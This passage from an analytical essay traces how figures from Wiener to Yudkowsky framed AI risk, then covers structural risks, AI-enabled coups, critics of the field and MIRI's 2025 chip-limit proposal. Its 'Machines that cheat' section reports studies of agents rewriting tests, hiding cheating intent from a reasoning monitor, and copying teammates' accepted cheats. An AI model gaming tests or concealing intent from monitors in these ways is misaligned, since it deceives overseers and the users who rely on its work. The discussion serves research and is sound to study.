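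Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found it plausible that a mind picked at random would not care about humans, but he was much less convinced that human values were as fragile as the argument assumed, or that a hard takeoff would probably end badly without a proof of Friendliness. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. He therefore thought researchers could build robot maids and artificial toddlers, study their behaviour and then decide what to do next, which might include pausing. He was "a lot more worried about nasty humans" who might use early AIs for massive destruction.

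So far Goertzel fits the rule that people who expect a slow approach worry less about goals, but his later forecasts fit it less well. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) expected the gap between human-level AI and the Singularity to be much shorter than Kurzweil's 16 years. In Shapira's 2026 interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he expected a massive increase in ability within six to twelve months of human-level AI. He said it would take that long, rather than a week, only if the machine was cautious about altering itself.

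Yet he was most afraid of the months before superintelligence, when Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin might each control an early AI and race to improve it. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, an October 2025 reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Goertzel had already listed who owns and controls an AI among the things that would determine its effects. He feared that alarm about extinction would drive development underground or let a small elite capture the regulators. He also predicted that automation could cause mass unemployment, terrorism and "fascist crackdowns".

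Goertzel thought goals mattered. He told Shapira that builders should explicitly put compassion into an AI, and that he had a mathematical argument that a suitably designed AI would stay compassionate as it improved itself. He had also tried to show that an AI that began nasty would become kind, but had failed to convince even himself. He differed from Yudkowsky mainly in thinking that giving an AI a good start was "probably not that hard", and compared it to bringing up children. If he is wrong about that, his plan to spread control among many groups gives limited protection because, as he accepted, a network of superintelligences could be malevolent as a whole.

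Goertzel's politics also differ from the Extropian pattern. He says he was "sort of an anarcho-socialist" in those years and found the libertarians on the list annoying. He recalls that one friend there thought every molecule of air should have a barcode and that people should pay to breathe it. Goertzel still opposed restrictions on AI, so libertarian politics cannot be the only source of that opinion.

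### Hughes and democratic regulation

The sociologist James Hughes, who wrote *The Politics of Transhumanism*, wanted longer lives, enhanced bodies and better minds as much as More did. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued that people would get the full benefit only if democratic governments made the new technologies safe and available to everyone. He saw public regulation and public health care as ways to spread enhancement. In a 2001 essay on apocalyptic technologies, he had argued that regulation was a better response to them than the relinquishment Joy proposed.

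Hughes also wrote a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book in which Yudkowsky published his account of AI. He compared some expectations of the Singularity with religious beliefs about the end of the world. He warned that such beliefs can make people too hopeful, too fatalistic, or too ready to think that a small group of the righteous will decide what happens. Hughes shared the hopes of the outlook he criticized. His criticism does not refute the technical argument, since a small group might really build the first superintelligence.

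Hughes accepted the first step in the causal chain, that technology was good on balance, but rejected the second. He concluded that governments should help manage technology. Hostility to restriction was common among transhumanists, but it did not follow from their optimism.

### Wiener, Good and Russell

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was not a techno-optimist. In 1947 he publicly refused to help with guided missile research, and he later warned an American trade union leader that automation would put people out of work.

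Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, contains almost all of the goal-specification framing. He wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring a victory leave out what a country really wants, the machine may win by those rules and sacrifice the country.

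Norbert Wiener thought humans might lose control of a machine because they act so much more slowly than it does, even if it never improved itself or became superintelligent. He also saw danger in more than bad goals. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he had worried chiefly that some people would use machines to increase their control over the rest.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war, introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, five years after Wiener's article. He reasoned that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us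 how to keep it under control".

Good addressed the problem of control only in that brief condition. He was hopeful about the machine and expected an intelligence explosion, but he did not develop a theory of the machine's goals. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good suspected he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival", because he thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over.

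The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, made Wiener's warning the centre of *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that AI researchers had been wrong from the start to give machines fixed objectives. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. He also gave an example that requires neither superintelligence nor a takeoff. A program that chooses what people see on social media, and is scored by their clicks, may learn to make people more predictable.

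Russell's remedy was a machine that is uncertain about what people want. He and his colleagues had worked out the reasoning in a 2016 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner allows only good actions, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot therefore prefers to leave its off switch working, as long as it trusts the owner's judgement. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2001 idea of an AI that treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis.

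Russell is a weaker test than Wiener, who wrote before there was a transhumanist movement to influence him. Russell was hopeful that AI could raise living standards, and he did not reach the problem in isolation, since the 2009 edition of his textbook had cited Yudkowsky. But he was not a libertarian Extropian, and he campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons.

### Comparing the cases

| Person | Attitude to technology | Attitude to restriction | Expected takeoff | Main danger |
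|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Very hopeful | Opposed laws on AI | Possibly hours, with one winner | The machine's goals |
| Hanson | Hopeful | Relied on general laws | Fast, but shared by many | Attempts to take over |
| More | Hopeful | Opposed | Gradual | Lost benefits; a state able to ban AI |
| Kurzweil | Very hopeful | Opposed for AI, accepted for some viruses | Gradual merger with people | Bad values in society |
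| Goertzel, 2026 | Hopeful | Opposed | A year or less | The people who control early AI |
| Hughes | Hopeful | Favoured democratic regulation | Not part of his case | Unequal access and weak public control |
| Wiener | Worried | Refused military work | None | The machine's purpose, and its users |
| Good, 1965 | Hopeful | Wanted the machine early | Explosive | Loss of control |
| Russell | Hopeful | Favoured some | His case does not need one | The machine's fixed objective |

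Optimism was neither sufficient nor necessary for framing AI risk as a goal-specification problem. Hanson, More, Kurzweil, Goertzel and Hughes were all optimists but saw other dangers, while Wiener used this framing without being an optimist. Distrust of restriction doesn't explain the framing either, because More and Goertzel share that distrust and still see the danger elsewhere.

These nine prominent people are far from a random sample. Several of them influenced one another, and some became prominent by disagreeing with Yudkowsky. One counterexample is enough to refute "always", but nine cases cannot show whether optimists were somewhat more likely than other people to adopt the framing. That would take a count of ordinary members of the Extropians list. The closest available evidence is Goertzel's recollection, reported to Shapira, that perhaps 10 per cent of the list thought it obvious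 that humans were nowhere near the limit of possible intelligence. If he remembers correctly, most of these optimists lacked a belief that Yudkowsky's argument depends on.

Among transhumanists, the kind of AI takeoff people expected is a better predictor of whether they framed AI risk as a goal-specification problem, but only if it includes how many winners they expected as well as how fast the takeoff would be. Speed alone gives the wrong prediction for Hanson and Goertzel. Outside the movement, even the two together fail for Wiener, who framed the risk this way but expected no takeoff.

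Wiener, Russell and Yudkowsky all feared that nobody would be able to correct a machine after starting it with the wrong goal. Yudkowsky feared this because of the takeoff, Wiener because computers are fast, and Russell because a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist correction. Kurzweil expected the market to correct mistakes along the way, Hanson relied on law and competition, and Goertzel relied on experiments with early machines. Whether each person expected mistakes to be correctable sorts the cases more neatly than their optimism or their views on takeoff, but this pattern comes from nine people and needs testing on others.

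Wiener and Russell also show that someone can see AI risk as a problem of badly specified goals and still fear other dangers. Wiener worried about people who would use machines to control others, and Russell about governments that would let weapons choose their own targets.

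## What a definition by goals leaves out

Wiener worried about both faulty machines and the people who would use them. According to the fifth step of the causal chain, however, the goal-specification framing drew attention to faulty machines and away from other dangers.

A definition of danger is narrow if some disasters do not count as failures under it. Researchers may still study those disasters, since people often work on problems that their preferred definition leaves out. Even if researchers neglect them, optimism about technology need not be the reason.

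### An AI that does what its owner wants

A defence minister whose AI runs the army's drones and communications could tell it to arrest the cabinet and silence the opposition. The AI's goal would include everything the minister cares about, so it would spare the minister's friends, keep the power stations running and stop when told to. In the Riemann Hypothesis story, by contrast, the machine kills everyone because its goal leaves out nearly everything people care about. Past usurpers needed thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom might have refused, but the minister would need only the AI.

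Critch and Russell write in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, that researchers have come to use "AI alignment" for the problem of making one system serve one user's interests. By that standard, a coup that AIs carry out for their user involves no alignment failure. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, commented that if somebody told AIs to take over a country and they handed that person power, it would look as if "alignment is working".

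Yudkowsky's wider standard requires a Friendly AI to be good for humanity, so he could say that the minister's machine has the wrong goals. But this treats the coup as a design fault, even though the machine has the design its owner wanted. A better theory of goals would not help, because the minister would not use it. An overseer AI like the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2001 might make coups impossible, but somebody would have to build it first. His 2003 argument that skilled builders would have nothing to fight over assumes that they would want to build it.

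Better research on goals can reduce the total danger of a takeover while increasing the danger from owners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI powerful enough to take over a country has a 50 per cent chance of obeying its owner and otherwise takes over by itself, and that one owner in ten would order a coup. The chance of a machine takeover is then 50 per cent, and the chance of an owner takeover is 5 per cent. If better research raises the chance of obedience to 90 per cent, the chance of a machine takeover falls to 10 per cent and the chance of an owner takeover rises to 9 per cent. The total falls from 55 to 19 per cent, so the research is well worth doing, but the owners' share of the danger rises from an eleventh to nearly half. The danger from owners could be higher still, since owners who trust their machines may be more tempted to attempt a coup.

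The same commenter pointed out that a coup would also make it easier for a machine to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and they could not easily use other people to control it. So even someone who worried only about machines' goals would have a reason to prevent coups.

### Harm without a culprit

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell had both worked within the goal-specification framing before they wrote *TASRA*. Critch had written a research agenda with Yudkowsky and others in 2016, and in 2019 Russell had used one human and one machine as a model for humanity and all its machines. In *TASRA* they observed that most papers on society-wide or existential risks from AI had concentrated on a single misaligned system, though they did not count the papers. They wrote that Russell's earlier view of one human and one machine "is not enough".

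They sorted every risk into one of six types using a series of yes-or-no questions. They first asked whether one group is mainly accountable for the technology. If so, they asked whether its creators expected a major effect on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they were acting for a state. The last column of the table below applies the test of the obedient machine to each type.

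| Type of risk | When it applies | Example | Could it happen if each system did what its makers wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is mainly accountable | Automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people | Yes |
| Bigger than expected | The creators expected little effect | A popular advice chatbot leads whole groups of friends to quit their jobs | Possibly |
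| Worse than expected | The creators expected a large effect but little risk | An email assistant learns to make users anxious, because anxious users accept more of its suggestions | No |
| Wilful indifference | The creators foresaw harm but did not intend it | A company ignores staff who warn that a profitable system is hurting its users | Yes |
| Criminal weaponization | Criminals intended harm | Somebody adapts delivery drones to carry explosives | Yes |
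| State weaponization | A state intended harm | A government uses drones for mass killing | Yes |

The goal-specification framing fits the email assistant best. Its makers wanted it to help people write to one another, but they scored it on how often people sent its suggestions. The framing also partly explains what goes wrong in some of the other cases, but in most of them a machine can do exactly what its makers want and still cause the damage.

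The minister's coup belongs in the last row if the government built the AI. A coup by a colonel who bought the AI from a company is harder to place, because the questions are about the creators' intentions, not the users'. Critch and Russell seem to have missed this gap, since their example of a criminal risk is repurposed delivery drones.

Their real example of harm without a culprit is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market in minutes. People later reversed the damage. In one of their invented stories, employers use an algorithm to predict whether job applicants will be arrested within a year. People it rates as likely to be arrested cannot find work, some of them steal, and the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. Its predictions come true partly because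 employers and police act on them, so it might even look accurate when tested.

Critch and Russell's most ambitious story ends with a threat to humanity. Competing companies sell software that helps managers make decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that automate fully can offer lower prices, and those that keep human workers fall behind. Eventually a group of automated companies in mining, construction, power and transport, called a "production web", can supply one another with everything they need. For years the web provides people with cheap goods. Then it begins to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but by then people depend on it and cannot agree on when or how to shut it down.

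The web is a structural risk, even though every machine in it also has a badly chosen goal. Someone who favours the goal-specification framing could fairly describe it as the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe with more machines, since the software learned to seek profit and market share by copying human business leaders, and nobody gave it the goal of keeping people alive. But if one company had given its software a kinder goal that raised its costs, it would have met the same fate as the companies that kept their human workers, and the rest of the web would have carried on. Good goals would have prevented the disaster only if nearly every company had adopted them, which would probably have taken a law or an agreement.

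Critch and Russell therefore wanted governments to regulate algorithms much as the FDA regulates food and drugs. Yudkowsky had cited that agency's delays to explain his early hostility to regulation. Critch and Russell compared harmful algorithms to traces of lead in food, which can damage people's minds even though nobody notices anything wrong with a particular meal. They also suggested making companies report their use of computing power, which resembles Hibbard's idea of counting chips and would work without a theory of any machine's goals.

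The classification does not show how likely the risks are. The paper acknowledges that covering every case proves little, since sorting risks by whether they arise on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

### Losing control a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger that could arise without a disobedient machine or a human plotter. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they want wages, and the customer can pay for it mainly because somebody needs the customer's work too. Voting and boycotts give people some deliberate control, but the need for human labour helps keep these systems serving people even when nobody is thinking about it. If machines do the work better and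 more cheaply, that need disappears.

For more than a century, about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to workers. Suppose automation makes the economy ten times larger while labour's share falls to 10 per cent. Total wages then rise from 0.6 to 1.0 times the original output, so workers are two-thirds richer on average, but they have lost most of their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that prosperity could hide it. The disempowerment becomes absolute if people can no longer afford necessities. If land prices also rise tenfold, the higher wages will buy only a sixth as much land as before.

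Governments could also come to need people less. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their work. Even cruel governments of the past needed people, so their subjects had some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. Automating armies and government offices could remove this limit on how badly a government can treat its people.

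Every AI in this story could be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. It recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's economic needs are met.

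The obvious objection is that people would notice and vote to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on influencing politicians and public opinion. This is plausible, but it is a political forecast, and automation could also provoke a revolt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by leading voters to shut down data centres.

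Kulveit and colleagues keep the language of goals but apply the word "alignment" to economies and states as well as machines, meaning how far each satisfies what people want. Researchers trained to think about badly chosen goals can therefore extend the idea to institutions. But Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2025 most discussion of AI risk was still about either deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or a sudden takeover by misaligned systems. By then the field was considering risks beyond machines' goals, although its usual examples of misuse involved criminals and terrorists more than governments or the owners of AI companies.

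### What the critics have shown

Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, blame technical habits. They compare AI safety with research on fairness in machine learning and on robots that work with people. In their account, each field grew out of a particular fear: extinction, inequality or accidents. Researchers then expressed these fears mathematically and lost some of the social setting. For example, engineers may model how self-driving cars affect traffic without asking whether such cars should dominate transport. Andrus and colleagues also warn of "the solutionism trap", the mistaken belief that technology alone can solve a political problem.

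This is evidence against blaming transhumanism alone. Research on fairness and research on robots have other origins, yet Andrus and colleagues see similar traps in both. They trace the habits of AI safety to its preoccupation with extinction and to tools borrowed from economics, such as models of perfectly rational agents. But they interpreted the history of the three fields without measuring anything, so they show that abstraction and neglect of politics occur together, not that one causes the other. They also mention work on AI arms races by AI safety researchers, so the field did not neglect politics entirely.

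The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broader accusation that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad human-like abilities, has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that its supporters use the language of safety while power becomes more concentrated. Their 2024 paper examines why companies want to build AGI, and they introduce it on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page run by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres relied on the writings of leading figures, reporting on financial ties, and histories of eugenics.

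Such evidence can establish that the same people and donors turn up in several movements, but not what any of them would have believed without the others. The accusation is also mainly about why people build AGI, not why some of them describe its danger as a problem of goals. In a reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything. It predicts little about where people think the danger lies, since Hanson, More, Goertzel and Yudkowsky all belong under it and disagree.

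Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues come closer to describing a cause. In their 2024 paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they trace ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and keeps reading the community's forums after work. They also describe how the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund put large sums into the community in 2022, before his company went bankrupt.

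This shows how a way of describing AI danger could spread and survive after its inventors changed their minds. The same process could equally spread a description based on competition or tyranny, so it does not explain why this community started with goals. It also does not distinguish students whom the forums persuaded from those who joined because they already agreed. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would better test the effect of the money.

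Money may also explain the narrowing, even without transhumanism. In *Introduction for the special issue*, which appeared in the same journal as Gebru and Torres's paper, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer scientists can publish. A company has an obvious reason to prefer research on its machines' goals to research on whether it should own them. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation, cites OpenAI's grants for research on aligning superhuman AI as a sign of where resources are going. But the Singularity Institute was a tiny charity when Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, so corporate money is unlikely to explain how the framing began, though it might explain why it lasted.

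None of these critics compares otherwise similar people who differ in their optimism about technology. Their evidence is therefore consistent with the causal chain, but equally consistent with one that starts from mathematical training or donors' interests.

### Counting papers

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025) presents what they call the first large-scale measurement of the division between AI safety and AI ethics. They write that when AI fails, safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame social systems that reproduce old injustices. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these 6,442, 44.6 per cent were purely about safety, 45.9 per cent purely about ethics,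 and 9.5 per cent about both.

Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers together. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one camp. Only 5 per cent of papers provided more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7 per cent.

The method probably produces some of this separation. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by their papers, so when two people write a safety paper together, it counts towards both their records and makes them more likely to be placed in the same camp. The camps also overlap more than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests, because 51 per cent of the authors in the comparison had a mixed record.

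The nearly equal numbers of papers are weak evidence against the complaint that fear of extinction has crowded out research on present harms. But two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics or fairness, and the count excludes papers that appeared only online, so the true balance could be different.

Neither figure shows whether the goal-specification framing narrowed the field. The count begins in 2020, about twenty years after Yudkowsky adopted the framing, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. "Safety" and "ethics" are also the wrong categories, because a paper on military coups or on races between AI companies could fall under either or neither. To find out, someone would have to sort the safety papers into those about a machine's goals, its owners and its competitors, and then check whether the proportions changed as the framing spread.

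How AI safety is defined also affects such counts. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Roytburg and Miller's two camps would then belong to one field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the definition appealing but say it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk. This suggests that people in the field use the term more narrowly than they need to.

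### Machines that cheat

A narrow definition can still pick out a serious problem, and researchers have plenty of evidence of machines pursuing the wrong thing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reviews work on reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. Some coding agents rewrite the test files or write code that outputs exactly the answer a test expects. Punishing reward hacking can make it harder to detect. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. Once the monitor's verdict counted towards the training score, agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

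Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that this sort of problem could end in catastrophe. Training can make systems very good at achieving what people can measure, which is not always what they want, and it might also produce systems that seek influence. This is the old problem of specifying goals, except that the model learns its goal from how it is scored instead of from a written specification.

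To study what happens when such agents work together, Vaid gave them programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or tailor their code to them, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

Only 7 per cent of agents working alone did this. Others worked in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models:

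| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting figure seems to come from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid showed that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When agents worked in a team without it, only 4 of 68 did.

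Vaid kept each model unchanged and altered what it saw, so the shared record caused the extra cheating. The change also seems to have been temporary. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not. But when a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. If "goals" means something lasting inside the model, the teammates' example did not change Luna's goals much.

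Someone who blames goals can point to Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the same kind of accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Luna cheated more often than Terra, though OpenAI made both, so how a company trains each model presumably matters too. On this view, Luna already had a weak commitment to the rules, and the record exposed it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* offers some support from outside the laboratory. In one incident, cheating spread among agents through a message board that they probably would not have found unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat.

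A company that tested Luna alone would have seen a cheating rate of 7 per cent and might have thought it acceptable. The rate reached 94 per cent only when the model, the faulty test and the teammate's accepted cheat were combined. Rejecting cheats was not enough to prevent further cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.

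In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, a single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. After three more rounds, the share of agents cheating had grown from 11 to 30 per cent. When honest agents gave warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warnings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes another group in which cheating spread, and Vaid notes that some of those agents reported it but had no way to stop it.

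These experiments only partly illustrate structural risk. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every agent that copied it broke an explicit rule, whereas the companies in the production web could obey all their instructions and still ruin the planet. The tasks were also all programming problems of one kind. But the experiments show that a fault can depend on both a machine's goals and its surroundings, so examining either one alone may not be enough to find it.

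To fix this, OpenAI can train its next model to behave more like Claude. A business that rents agents from several companies can't retrain them, but it can follow Vaid's advice and run hidden tests before labelling any agent's work as accepted.

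## Keeping the diagnosis while calling for limits, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their largest systems for six months. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that month that he had not signed it because it asked for too little. He called on governments to halt large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for themselves or their armies. He also wanted them to track advanced chips and be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war.

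Twenty-two years earlier he had argued that regulation and relinquishment would make matters worse. If he had kept framing AI risk as a goal-specification problem because he opposed restriction, his account of the danger should have changed once he dropped that opposition.

### Much the same danger

His account changed very little. In the *Time* article, the AI neither loves nor hates people but can use their atoms for something else. It gets into the physical world by ordering proteins from laboratories, much as it did in *Creating Friendly AI*.

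Yudkowsky made the case at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). One part of the argument differs from the Riemann Hypothesis story, in which the machine wants exactly what its programmers told it to want. Developers today train an AI rather than writing its goals. They adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well, and they cannot tell from the numbers what it has come to want. Yudkowsky compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. People who understand that still use contraception, and an AI might likewise know what its makers want without caring. In this version, the danger still lies in one powerful system's goals, but choosing better goals no longer removes it, because developers don't know how to give an AI the goals they choose.

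MIRI's most detailed policy proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its technical governance team. Yudkowsky is not a co-author. Scher and colleagues begin with dangers from AI as a tool, including mass unemployment, wars, biological weapons and police states, all of which they think humanity could probably survive. They think it would be worse, and harder to reverse, if AIs took over and people died as a side effect of goals that do not include human survival.

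MIRI's staff also write that AI companies worried about catastrophe are stuck in a race that none of them can end alone. They expect that if somebody did build an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control it, perhaps permanently. They therefore know about the dangers from competition and from powerful users, but rank them second. Concern for human survival is a doubtful reason for that ranking, because a permanent dictatorship would also be an existential risk if it destroyed most of humanity's potential.

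### Why he changed his mind about law

In 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that Friendliness would take at most a tenth of the programming time needed for the rest of an AI. In *Time* he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least thirty years. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

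This pessimism is enough to reverse his 2001 conclusion, by his own reasoning at the time. He had warned that a failed ban could raise the risk. But if the risk without a ban is already close to 100 per cent, a failed ban can hardly raise it further, so even a small chance of success is worth having.

Pessimism cannot be the whole explanation. He already found the problem "very hard" in 2003, and in 2004 he was expecting the Earth to vanish, yet his institute spent most of the next two decades on technical research. The technology also changed. In 2001 he feared that a lone hacker would eventually be able to build an AI in a basement. By 2025 the most advanced systems needed thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers, which is why, according to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could enforce a limit. Politicians had also started to take the danger seriously. His distrust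 of legislators may also have delayed him, but there is no way to tell how much.

Part of that distrust remains. Scher and colleagues considered having governments license and regulate AI development, but rejected it because nobody knows how to align an advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". Yudkowsky had similarly said in 2001 that no inspector could tell whether an AI was really Friendly, and concluded that a law would not help. MIRI's staff instead conclude that the law should forbid advanced AI altogether, because inspectors could enforce a ban by counting chips, without having to judge an AI's goals.

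### Hibbard's rule and MIRI's limits

In 2003 Yudkowsky had challenged Bill Hibbard to write a regulation specific enough to enforce, and Hibbard had answered with a rule for fast learning machines. MIRI's draft has a good deal in common with it:

| | Hibbard, 2003 | MIRI's draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit measures | Operations per second | Total operations used in training |
| Approval needed above | 10¹⁵ per second | 10²² |
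| Complete ban above | None | 10²⁴ |
| Condition for going ahead | Human happiness as the only initial goal | Approved methods, under inspection |
| Limits on research | None | Bans work that leads towards superintelligence |

Hibbard's limit applied to a machine's speed, while MIRI's applies to the total number of operations in a training run. A machine running at Hibbard's threshold of 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 116 days to reach MIRI's lower limit and nearly 32 years to reach the upper one. MIRI's draft is therefore more lenient for a machine of that speed, since the machine would need no approval until it reached the lower limit. But Hibbard would have let a licensed project build a machine a million times faster, which could pass MIRI's upper limit in about 17 minutes if it worked on a single training run.

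MIRI's draft also bans concentrations of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which happens to be Hibbard's threshold. In the less precise arithmetic that developers use to train AI, a single H100 can do that much, so the limit would be about 16 times looser than his. Somebody with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about two years at full speed, or four at half speed.

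These limits would stop new training runs on the scale of recent models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

A limit on computing gets weaker as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, 10²² operations would achieve in a little over four years what 10²⁴ achieve today. Home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too. Yudkowsky used a similar argument in 2001 to argue that a ban would fail, while MIRI's staff now conclude from it that a ban must cover research as well as chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they propose monitoring their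 work through interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers.

This is the harshest part of the plan and the hardest to enforce, since a good idea about software can be worked out in a notebook. A single invention can also bring years of ordinary progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

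Scher and colleagues also accept Yudkowsky's old objection that a partial ban leaves AI development to whoever ignores the ban. They think an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Their coalition would therefore start with the United States and China, put pressure on other countries through export controls and sanctions, and disrupt secret projects if those measures failed. They admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement.

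The draft does not specify a goal for a superintelligence. In 2003, Yudkowsky called Hibbard's happiness clause fatal and did not respond to Hibbard's proposals for controlling chips. In 2025, Yudkowsky's institute proposed chip controls without the clause.

### An exception for one technology

MIRI's staff have not turned against technology in general. They write that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies" and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their draft allows self-driving cars and other specialised AI. In *Time*, Yudkowsky said that if he could write the law freely, he might exempt AIs trained only on biology problems, as long as they did not learn to talk or plan. In interviews since 2023 he has also suggested using the time gained to make people more intelligent, an old transhumanist aim he was already promoting in 2002.

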